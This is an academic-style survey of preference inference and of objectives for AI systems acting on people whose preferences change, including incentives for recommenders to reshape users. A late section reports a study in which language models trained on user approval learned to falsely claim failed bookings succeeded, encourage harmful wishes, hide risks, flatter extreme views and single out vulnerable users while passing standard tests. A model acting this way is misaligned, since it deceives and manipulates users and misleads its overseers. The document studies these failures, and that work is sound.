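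This test also assumes that the forager seeks the food it prefers. If it sought the food it liked less, every choice would mean the opposite. This possibility is hard to rule out from behaviour alone.

### Any behaviour fits any preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. They give the observer more information than any real observer has, namely the agent's whole policy π, which covers what it would do in every possible situation. The observer therefore already knows how the agent would respond to being told the layout. Even so, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner for which

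$$p(R) = \pi$$

The proof takes one line, because p can be a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much, because some absurd explanations are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. Here are three short but absurd explanations for a forager that always goes to the berries.

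| What the forager values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Goes to the berries by rote |
| Doing exactly what it does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not doing what it does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Each explanation adds only a few lines to the shortest program for the forager's behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, so these are all close to the minimum length. A believable account of a human being is probably longer, because it would have to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

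Reversing both what an agent wants and whether it seeks or avoids it turns a believable explanation of its behavior into another of about the same length. For example, "it wants berries and seeks what it wants" is hardly simpler than "it wants nuts and avoids what it wants".

The argument about simplicity isn't conclusive. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also offer only informal arguments that believable explanations are longer than absurd ones. The reversed explanation is a more serious problem because it doesn't depend on that claim.

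If an assistant trying to help the agent can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. For example, an assistant that has to bring the forager one of two foods can do no better than toss a coin.

### What the result leaves open

An observer can still predict an agent's behaviour without knowing whether its preferences or its beliefs have changed. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable for this purpose. The difference matters only to someone who acts on the agent's preferences, such as the assistant choosing the agent's lunch.

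The result also doesn't rule out inferring preferences with extra assumptions. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions", and hope that a few of them, plus enough data, will be enough to infer preferences.

An observer might also look inside the agent. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the unlikely pair. Both the goals and the beliefs are opposites, so they lead to the same action. The observer could tell which explanation is right by checking whether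 her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the procedure mean, which is hard to work out for a program and much harder for a brain. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would be easier, but the observer would again have to assume that she pursues what she wants.

Changed preferences are harder to identify when the system itself may have caused the change. Suppose a system shows people a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product. The advertisement may have made them like the product, or it may have left their preferences unchanged and pushed them into a choice that serves those preferences badly. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system "overrides" a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by that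 function. This definition is useful, but applying it requires knowing the reward function first, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is correct.

### When the agent sees further ahead

An agent can change its choices without changing its preferences, either by learning a new fact or by starting to see further ahead. *Preference at First Sight* (Liu, 2016) represents a decision as a branching tree of actions. The agent has a preference order over all the points in the tree, and a "sight function" specifies which later points it can see from each one. The agent judges the furthest visible points by its preference order alone, then works backwards, giving each earlier point the value of the best visible point it leads to.

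Suppose two first moves have face values of 1 and 2, but the move worth 1 leads to an outcome worth 3. An agent that sees one step ahead takes the move worth 2, while an agent that sees two steps ahead takes the move worth 1. Both agents have the same underlying preference order, but the rankings they use to choose between the moves are reversed.

In another of Liu's examples, an agent chooses left or right twice. It likes right-right best, then left-left, right-left and left-right. Suppose it makes these choices on two days and sees more on the second day.

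| Day | Outcomes visible at the start | First move | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Left-right, right-left | Right | Right-right |
| Tuesday | Left-left, left-right, right-left | Left | Left-left |

On Monday, the agent goes right because it prefers right-left to left-right, then discovers right-right and takes it. On Tuesday, it heads for left-left and never discovers right-right. Liu uses the example to show that seeing more can lead to a worse outcome. An observer who assumes that the agent always sees all four outcomes will mistakenly conclude that it liked right-right best on Monday and left-left best on Tuesday.

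Liu proves that a short-sighted agent reaches the same outcomes as a fully sighted one exactly when two conditions hold. The next step towards every best outcome must always be visible, and the visible part of the path must look at least as good as every alternative, with ties only between paths that lead to a best outcome. When both hold, an observer can treat the agent's final outcome as its favourite. But the observer has to know what the agent can see to check the conditions.

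*A Model of Limited Foresight* (Kochov, 2009) proposes a way to distinguish limited foresight from beliefs about probabilities. Suppose an investment pays $10 in period 2 if a coin lands heads, or $10 in period 3 if it lands tails. Someone who understands that it always pays $10 in total, and doesn't mind waiting, should value it at exactly $10, however likely they think heads is. Now suppose another investment's payments also always add up to $10 but depend on more distant events. Someone who can't foresee those events may value it at less than $10. The lower value reveals limited foresight and can't come from beliefs about probabilities, because those don't affect the total.

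One period later, the same person may understand the second investment and value it at $10 whatever has happened in the meantime. Kochov attributes this apparent dynamic inconsistency to the person noticing something they couldn't have planned for.

### Asking the same question twice

Economists often test for time inconsistency by asking people to choose in advance and then choose again later. If people learn something in between, a changed choice is hard to interpret. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, study preferences with a single peak, where options lie along a line and get worse with distance from the favourite. They prove that revised choices count against time consistency only when the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one.

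Suppose the forager chooses berries on Sunday for delivery on Friday, and may hear by Friday that the berries are sour. The news could explain why it sometimes switches to nuts, but not why it switches whatever it hears, because a consistent forager would then have chosen nuts on Sunday. Such reversals are rare, so experiments that compare early and late choices need stronger assumptions to identify inconsistency than researchers may have realised. Strack and Taubinsky show that inconsistency is identifiable when an experiment can measure how much people would pay to get one option instead of the other.

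Which questions the experimenter repeats also matters. Someone whose ranking of two rewards reverses when both are delayed equally may still stick to a plan to wait when the day comes. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) reports experiments that separate such reversals from actual changes of plan, and from changes in how people answer the same question on different dates. At least half of the subjects were time consistent, so treating every apparent reversal as a broken plan would misjudge many people.

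### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

An observer can also estimate the probabilities of several explanations at once. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for a simulated person walking to lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two doughnut shops. The algorithm compares many possible walkers, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptations and how randomly they act. It computes how likely each walker would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to update that walker's probability.

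In one episode, the walker takes the shortest route towards the café but turns in at a doughnut shop on the way. This suggests a naive chooser who wanted to eat at the café and gave in to temptation. In another, the walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. The walker may be a sophisticated chooser avoiding temptation or, if the noodle shop is closed, someone who wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café.

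Over three lunches, the walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as random. Evans and colleagues showed the same three lunches to 50 people, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that most people reason as the algorithm does.

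Their other experiments give better support. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had gone to the café before, they rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two routes. Another 71 people, who didn't have that background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The algorithm also scored those explanations higher.

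However, there is no fact about what this imaginary walker wanted, so the experiments can show only that the algorithm's inferences match people's. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, such a match means that both rest on the same assumptions, which may or may not be correct. The algorithm also keeps the walker's tastes fixed, which excludes another explanation for the three lunches. Someone who went off doughnuts for a day would leave the same record.

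### Watching someone learn

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulates observers who watch an agent that is still learning. In its simplest example, one action usually yields an apple and the other usually yields a banana. An experienced agent that likes apples will mostly take the first action. If both actions are equally likely to yield an apple, an observer can't infer an experienced agent's taste from its choices. But an observer who sees the fruit can still infer a learner's taste, because a learner tends to repeat an action that has just produced the fruit it likes and to switch after the other fruit.

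They also compared learners with experienced agents in 200 runs of small random decision problems, with 200 attempts in each run. A single attempt by a learner gave the observer less information about its reward function than one by an experienced agent, but the learner revealed more over all the attempts. This is because the learner's actions give weaker evidence about many things, namely how it likes each result so far, while the experienced agent's actions repeatedly give evidence only about what it considers the best behaviour. In a grid world, the learner could be more informative when both agents acted quite randomly, but the experienced agent was more informative when they acted more precisely.

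This evidence is useful only if the observer knows that the agent is learning. The grid world had 25 possible reward functions, so the observer initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts by a learner, an observer who mistook it for an experienced agent still gave the true function a probability barely above 4%. Mistaking an experienced agent for a learner was about as bad. Getting the details of the learning method wrong did less harm. When the learner's method was in the middle of the range that Giles and Chan tried, most observers who assumed another method from that range gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%.

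All these agents were programs with fixed preferences. A forager that switches from berries to nuts may have just discovered nuts, or it may already have known about them and come to prefer them. An observer who assumes that the forager must be learning rules out a changed preference from the start.

### Comparing outcomes instead of watching actions

Another approach is to let the agent judge results, so that its beliefs about how to get them matter less. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider people who watch two short clips of a robot and say which they prefer. A person may care both about what happens in a clip and about what they expect to happen next. The model gives a clip h that lasts T steps a score:

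$$\mathrm{score}(h) = r(s_0,a_0) + \dots + r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1}) + V(s_T)$$

The person then chooses h over another clip h′ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\mathrm{score}(h')-\mathrm{score}(h)}}$$

The reward function r represents the person's goals. V is their estimate of how well things will go after the clip ends, so it depends on their beliefs, true or false. With enough varied comparisons, an algorithm can estimate r and V separately.

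Marklund and Van Roy tested this on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that walls stopped the robot, while the other thought it could leave through one wall and come back in through the opposite one, so every corner seemed close to the goal. The two people made different choices, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. With rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the typical error fell to 0.1 after about 15,000 choices.

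If both clips end in the same state, the two V terms cancel and only the rewards matter. Using such pairs sped up learning, especially when expectations about the future strongly influenced choices. An observer could do the same with the forager by showing it clips of two days that both end in the burrow, one with a meal of berries and the other of nuts, and asking it to choose. If its choice changes from one month to the next, a new belief about the patches can't be the reason. The forager might still have learned that berries make it ill, unless the clips run long enough to show the illness.

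According to their theorem, if r and V fit all the person's choices between clips, then r correctly ranks complete futures. The theorem assumes that a reward function can represent the person's goals, that the person judges each clip by imagining the future in one consistent way, and that they see everything in the clip that affects the reward. If people instead judge each action by how good it seems given their false beliefs, the method can mistake those beliefs for goals. Both simulated people chose according to the formula that the algorithm was fitting, so the experiment couldn't reveal this problem. A real person would take about 42 hours to make 15,000 choices at ten seconds each, and their preferences might change during that time.

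### Guarantees for an agent that is still learning

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what can be guaranteed by an observer who sees a learner's states and actions but not its rewards. They consider two kinds of learner. A "no-regret" learner may behave in any way, as long as its average regret against the best fixed policy shrinks to zero. A "Boltzmann" learner always chooses somewhat randomly, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of its estimated values, and these estimates approach the true values.

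| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities of an expert who acts slightly randomly | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Impossible | Possible, up to a constant |

To find a no-regret learner's best action, the observer can copy the learner's previous action. The observer then repeats the learner's mistakes one step later. If there is only one state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the learner's regret by at most 1, which is the most the observer can lose on its first guess.

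An observer cannot recover the rest of the learner's preferences because a no-regret learner may never reveal them. A forager that always eats berries has no regret whether nuts are worthless or exactly as good as berries. The observer cannot distinguish these cases from any record of its meals, so in at least one of them the observer's error grows in proportion to time.

A Boltzmann learner's mistakes give more away. If there is one state and the forager picks berries with frequency p, the observer can estimate the difference in value between berries and nuts as

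$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where β measures how precisely the forager chooses. If it eats berries 88% of the time and β is 2, berries are worth about 1 more than nuts. If the observer wrongly takes β to be 1, the estimate doubles. When the learner's own total error grows no faster than √T over T steps, the observer's grows at about √T too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so its average error approaches zero. The guarantee is weak for actions that the learner rarely takes.

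The conjectures in the table concern specific rates. With one state, an observer whose value estimates are all within e of the truth loses at most 2e by acting on them, so the result about values already gives some guarantee for the best action.

All these results assume that the true reward never changes, which means that any trend in behaviour must come from learning. If the forager eats berries 88% of the time for 100 days, then changes its taste and eats nuts 88% of the time for the next 100, the observer's average for each food is 50%. The formula then implies that the forager is indifferent between the two foods, which was never true.

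### What an observer has to assume

Different methods need different assumptions from this list, and some are much safer than others.

- The agent usually goes for what it wants when it knows the facts. This is very plausible for a hungry animal with two foods in plain view. It is less plausible for an addict or a procrastinator.
- The observer knows what the agent believes and how far ahead it sees. An experimenter can get close to this by showing the agent every option and its result. In ordinary life, people often doubt what others tell them, and the telling may itself change what they want.
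- Preferences stay fixed while the observer collects its evidence. This is reasonable for lasting values over a few weeks. For cravings and moods it is a poor assumption, unless the observer can see what drives them and include it in the state.
- The observer knows roughly how the agent learns. The simulations of Giles and Chan suggest that a rough idea can be enough, but they tried only a few related learning methods and no human subjects.
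- The agent makes fewer mistakes when they would cost it more, and the observer knows how strong this effect is. This looks doubtful for people, since Dean and Neligh's subjects made more mistakes when the numbers of balls were closer, even at the same stakes. If someone often picks the worse of two options, they may care a great deal and simply find the options hard to tell apart.

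## Judging outcomes when preferences differ over time

An observer could get all of these assumptions right, and know exactly what the forager wants at every moment and how its taste will change, and still not know what would be best for the forager. For example, whether a forager that loves berries should change its taste to nuts depends on whether we judge each meal by the forager's taste when it eats that meal or by its taste now. The preference parameter θ changes in the same way under both methods, so including θ in the state doesn't determine which one to use.

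### The dynamic-reward MDP

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model around this gap. It describes an AI system that acts for a person whose preferences may change, partly because of what the system does. A dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, consists of

$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ P(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a),\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

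S and A are the usual sets of states and actions, Θ is the set of possible preference parameters, and each θ in Θ has its own reward function R_θ. Every reward function scores every step, including steps at which the person holds other preferences. The model can therefore represent someone who is content with their situation now but would once have hated the idea of being content with it.

The definition doesn't include an objective, so the modeller has to add one that scores each complete history of states, preferences and actions. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for any such objective, some ordinary MDP has the same optimal policies. Their proof puts the whole history into the state and gives the entire score as a reward at the end. Enlarging the state therefore works only after someone has decided whose preferences count.

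In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original self.

| Bob's preferences | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Believer's | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, the original Bob scores constant exposure at −300 and the believer scores it at 300. If we score each step by the preferences Bob has at the time, constant exposure totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing totals 30.

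In another example with the same rewards and transitions, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. When she is tired, she wants the trainer to leave her alone. Once she has energy, she wants the nudges, including those given when she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, yet an objective that depends only on the rewards and transitions must treat the two cases the same. A richer model could include whatever distinguishes the cases, but the modeller would first have to identify it.

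### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on several such examples. In one, an assistant can push Derek into becoming a poet, which is his greatest ambition, though he would hate the life if he had it. In another, a reader enjoys clickbait but becomes disillusioned with the recommendations after seeing it. The alternative is ordinary news, which counts as doing nothing. The table gives the best policy for each case, with Bob starting as his original self.

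| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Convert | Leave alone | Clickbait at the last step only |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Convert | Push until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait |
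| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait until disillusioned |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

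Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it, but it gives a system a reason to make people easier to please. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period roughly follow this objective. Suppose there are two reward functions, chance plays no part, and a change from the first to the second is permanent. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change.

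The case for final reward is that people often understand their lives better in hindsight. However, final reward gives no weight to what they wanted earlier, so it favours converting Bob even when only one step remains. The usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can still lead a system to change those preferences. Derek's initial ambition is best satisfied by making him a poet, after which he rates his life at −10 per step. If Bob starts as a believer, a system with this objective keeps him one and converts him back if he ever recovers.

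Natural shifts reward allows for growth by using the preferences Derek would have developed on his own. He would have kept his ambition, though, so the assistant still pushes him. The constrained version of real-time reward prevents influence but also rules out a tutor or therapist whose purpose is to help people change.

Myopic reward prevents any influence that takes several steps to increase reward, but it doesn't prevent clickbait, which increases reward in one step. It is also hard to tell whether a system is really myopic. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks only the next video but uses predictions of total viewing time to choose it. If it keeps retraining on the results and its predictions become accurate, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead.

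### What adding rewards assumes

The choice of objective can matter even when the reward functions agree, as a small example from Carroll and colleagues shows. The example has one state and two actions, "influence" and "do nothing". Influence gives the person the second set of preferences at the next step, and doing nothing gives them the first.

| Preferences | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
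| First | 5 | 0 |
| Second | 25 | 20 |

Under both reward functions, doing nothing scores 5 points more than influencing the person at every step. But influencing the person at one step adds 20 to the next step's score, whatever the system does at that next step, so a system that maximises real-time reward influences the person at every step except the last. The totals over ten steps, starting with the first preferences, are as follows.

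| Scored by | Never influence | Influence nine times, then stop |
|---|---|---|
| First preferences throughout | 50 | 5 |
| Second preferences throughout | 250 | 205 |
| Preferences at each step | 50 | 185 |

The person would reject the influence before it and after it, by the same 45 points. The real-time total favours it by 135.

The whole advantage comes from the extra 20 points in the second row of rewards. If we subtract 20 from both numbers in that row, the two reward functions become identical and influence scores 5, against 50 without it. The subtraction wouldn't change any choice the person makes while holding the second preferences, because it lowers every option equally. We therefore can't tell from choices between plans of the same length whether the 20 points belong there. Using a real-time sum means assuming that they do, that scores from different times share a scale and a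 zero point, and that those scores should be added.

A defender of real-time reward can accept this result and argue that the 20 points may stand for real happiness, so that the influenced person is better off whatever they prefer. Carroll and colleagues answer that when all of someone's preferences agree, a system should respect them. That answer is convincing if the scores measure what people want, but less so if they measure how people feel, since someone can be wrong about what will make them happy.

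Another possible defence in Bob's example is that, if the original Bob really objects to a lifetime as a believer, his −100 should grow with the length of that lifetime until conversion is no longer worthwhile. But the believer could then raise his own scores in response, the original Bob could raise his again, and the model has no rule for where this should stop.

### Present preferences only

Some philosophers have treated the same problem as one about how people should choose for themselves. One answer is to act on present preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare initial reward to the philosopher Derek Parfit's "present-aim theory", on which a person's current aims determine what it is rational to do, and future aims have no special weight. On this theory, values give a person reasons to act only while that person holds them. One advantage is that scores from different times never need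 to be compared.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes cases that test the view that only present preferences count. In one, Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a high-speed theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't then. On this view, it seems he should pay, because he likes thrills now. A defender of the view can reply that Erik's present preference is for thrills while he enjoys them, which already takes his future tastes into account.

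This reply doesn't work for Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to sign but knows that once he retires, he will want his children to have the money. His present preference is to overrule the later one. The defender has to say that the retired Fernando's wishes count only as much as the younger Fernando cares about them. If the agreement weren't binding, Fernando would also have the naive chooser's problem, because his later preferences would undo the plan.

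### Weighing all the selves

Pettigrew proposes that someone facing such a choice should think of themselves as a collective, made up of past, present and future selves with different values. The value of an option a is then

$$V(a)=\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_i \alpha_{h,i}\,U_{h,i}(h)$$

Here h is a complete course of events, U_{h,i}(h) is the value that the self at time i places on the whole of it, and the weights α add up to 1. Pettigrew averages values across selves because a self whose values the chooser ignored would have a complaint. He uses only the present self's probabilities because beliefs have a common aim, the truth, and the present self's best estimate serves all the selves.

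The book's running example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or take a job in conservation. She now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will rate police work at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change. Suppose her past selves have no weight, her present self has weight α, and her future self has weight 1 − α. Police work is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation is worth 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

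That answer depends on measuring both selves' desires on the same scale. If we halve the later officer's numbers, police work is worth 3α + 5(1 − α), which is below 5 for any positive α. Pettigrew measures the strength of a desire by the risks someone would take to satisfy it, but this gives each self a separate scale, as if one thermometer used Celsius and the other Fahrenheit.

Aneri could link the scales by imagining being each self and comparing the two, but the later self is hardest to imagine in the most important cases, such as becoming a parent. She could instead set every self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. But then someone who thinks of an even worse outcome has to raise the value of everything between that outcome and the best, though they care about those things no more than before. Pettigrew rejects both methods and argues that a related one works. He also argues that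 strength of desire is a real quantity, evident in hope and disappointment as well as in risk-taking. That is a good reason to think the comparison has an answer, even if the answer is hard to find.

The weighted average can also conflict with the preferences of every self involved. In the ten-step example with influence, one self has the first preferences and nine have the second. Their scores for the influenced course of events are 5 and 205, respectively. With equal weights, the average is 185, compared with 50 for never influencing. As before, this result depends on the 20 extra points.

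Pettigrew also considers the objection that the ranking can depend on how finely the chooser describes the outcomes. Suppose a future parent who doesn't yet know what their child is like will value a quiet child at 10 and a noisy one at −6. If they consider the two equally likely, they will value parenthood at 2. But if today's chooser expects this future self to have the noisy child, describing the outcome in that detail makes the same future worth −6. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. This removes the ambiguity by enlarging the state again, so the chooser must also list the concerns of possible selves they may never become.

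The hardest problem is choosing the weights. If later selves' preferences count, anyone who can create a satisfied later self can make almost any interference look justified. Pettigrew allows the weights to differ between courses of events, so the chooser could give a manipulated self a weight of zero, but only if they can already tell manipulation from legitimate change. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) observes that philosophers have discussed at length what changing preferences mean for rational choice, but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy. Carroll and colleagues add that someone who resets the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans even if each set of weights is reasonable.

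### Acting only on agreement

A more cautious position allows interference only when earlier and later preferences both support it. This position grew out of a debate about nudges, which steer people towards a choice without removing options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects, given full information and time to think, would judge themselves better off afterwards.

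Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a case where this test fails. Someone who prefers to remain child-free adopts a child because of a government nudge, then loves the child so much that they are glad they adopted. The nudge passes the test because it produced the preferences used to judge it. Deborah's case is more troubling. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty, and in three months the risk will be gone. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but her later gladness is a poor reason to conceive now.

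Pettigrew argues that it is not enough to ask a person both before and after their preferences change. According to Carroll and colleagues' summary, he settles on requiring the person to approve at both times, using preferences that already give some weight to their other selves.

ParetoUD, the last of the eight objectives, extends the idea of agreement to policies with many steps. It requires a policy π to do at least as well as doing nothing by every reward function that could come into force:

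$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

EU is the expected total reward. ParetoUD picks a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on for some θ without doing worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor all think staying stuck is worst, so an assistant may encourage either career.

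This approach never adds or compares scores from different preferences, so it avoids the problem in the ten-step example. Its weakness is that it often permits no action. Diana's preferences when tired, for example, can rule out every nudge. Carroll and colleagues reply that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That reply is fair when doing nothing is an option, but a news feed has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that treating ordinary news as the neutral choice is somewhat arbitrary. Someone choosing for themselves may have no neutral option either. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Cheragh will wish she had written a novel if she doesn't write it, but writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't.

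Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction in most real situations. They consider influence on preferences unavoidable and often good, since schools and health services shape people's preferences on purpose. They propose maximising an estimate of the person's well-being, within limits on how a system may change someone, instead of using a veto. One constraint limits conflict between the person's short-term wants and long-term values. Another limits how much the person objects to the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end. The second has the same flaw as final reward, because a thoroughly manipulated person won't object. It can only work alongside a separate limit on manipulation, and someone has to decide how strict each limit should be.

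### Preferences adapted to bad conditions

Agreement is also weak evidence when someone's preferences have adjusted to hardship. A forager that has lived for years where only bitter nuts grow might no longer want anything else. It would be content, so it would earn a high real-time reward. A helper who offered to lead it to berries would fail the agreement test, because the forager's present preferences give it no reason to go. The political theorist Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive, and Kanwal and Tran cite feminist scholars who argue that unequal power similarly shapes what people want from work and care.

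The usual response is to ask what the person would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Carroll and colleagues call this a privileged reward. Nobody can ask this idealised person, so a designer has to guess the answer and may substitute their own values.

ParetoUD could include the idealised preferences as one more reward function with a veto. This would stop a system from doing things an informed person would reject, but it wouldn't help the forager, because adding a veto can't allow an action that the existing ones forbid. To justify leading the forager to the berries, someone has to argue that its present preferences count for less, for a reason that doesn't apply equally to every preference the helper dislikes.

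### Evidence that optimisation changes or exploits people

Much of the evidence on how much of this happens in practice comes from simulations, and the main experiments predate 2025. In a 2022 study of recommender systems by Carroll and others, an algorithm inferred simulated users' changing preferences from their histories. The researchers evaluated recommendations by the preferences users would have developed without the system, which is the natural shifts objective. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites this study and one from 2023 as showing that recommenders can acquire incentives to influence users in harmful ways. Such simulations show what an optimiser would do if people changed as the programmers assumed, but they can't establish that people change that way.

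Williams and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. These users gave a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the model towards the responses that users liked, then repeated the cycle. The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations of four types.

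| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Success, though the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see this | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step | The good experience that users had if they took it | Leave out the drawbacks |
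| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this model scored the same as before training.

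The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this training.

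This experiment is good evidence that training a model on users' approval can teach it to exploit them, but much weaker evidence about changing preferences. In three of the four settings, the model took advantage of what users already wanted or couldn't see. It got more approval by changing what users did and how they later felt only in the advice setting, whose set-up Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. Most conversations lasted one or two turns, and attempts to train over as many as ten were too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The experiment therefore doesn't test the theorem that long horizons reward influence.

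No real users took part, because repeated trials would have been expensive and ethically questionable. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human judges about whether answers were correct, though that result concerns people's beliefs rather than their values.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) rely on older field experiments that measured effects on real people. In one, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users and changed the emotions they expressed in their posts. In another, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. A platform can evidently affect its users' moods and opinions, but neither experiment tested whether an algorithm changes people because this makes them easier to satisfy. To find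 out, researchers could randomly assign people to two recommenders, one trained for long-run engagement and one not, and ask both groups the same questions before and after about what they value.

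## When limited perception makes changing rewards useful

It is hard to judge whether a change in a forager's preferences is good for it using only its old and new preferences as standards. A fixed outside measure, such as the number of worms it eats, makes this easier. We can then ask whether a forager with limited perception would eat more worms if it pursued something other than worms, and if what it pursued changed with experience.

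The objective reward function measures an agent's success from outside, while the internal reward function defines what the agent learns and plans to get. Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) gives the example of a chess program whose designer cares only about winning. An internal reward for taking the opponent's queen may help the program win more often, because a win comes too late for the program to learn much from it about any one move.

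### A manager who comes to value production

Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod made an early version of the argument in *Coping with Complexity* (1984). Their factory manager repeatedly divides a fixed amount of labour between production and maintenance, with x units going to production. In a small version of their factory, the true output is

$$y = 10x - x^2 - 8$$

The loss of 8 comes from theft, which the manager doesn't know about. The manager believes output is y = bx − x² and estimates b from the latest result as y/x + x. The manager then chooses x = b/2, which would maximise output if this belief were true.

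The manager settles at x = 4, where output is 16. With b estimated at 8, the forecast is 8 × 4 − 16 = 16. The forecast matches the output, so nothing suggests a mistake, yet x = 5 would produce 17. The estimate of b is too low because the manager attributes the output lost to theft to less productive labour. Spread over 4 units of labour, a loss of 8 makes each unit look 2 less productive than it is.

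A manager who valued each unit of production labour at an extra 1.6, beyond what it produced, would settle at x = 5. The mistaken belief makes the manager undervalue production, and the added preference cancels the error.

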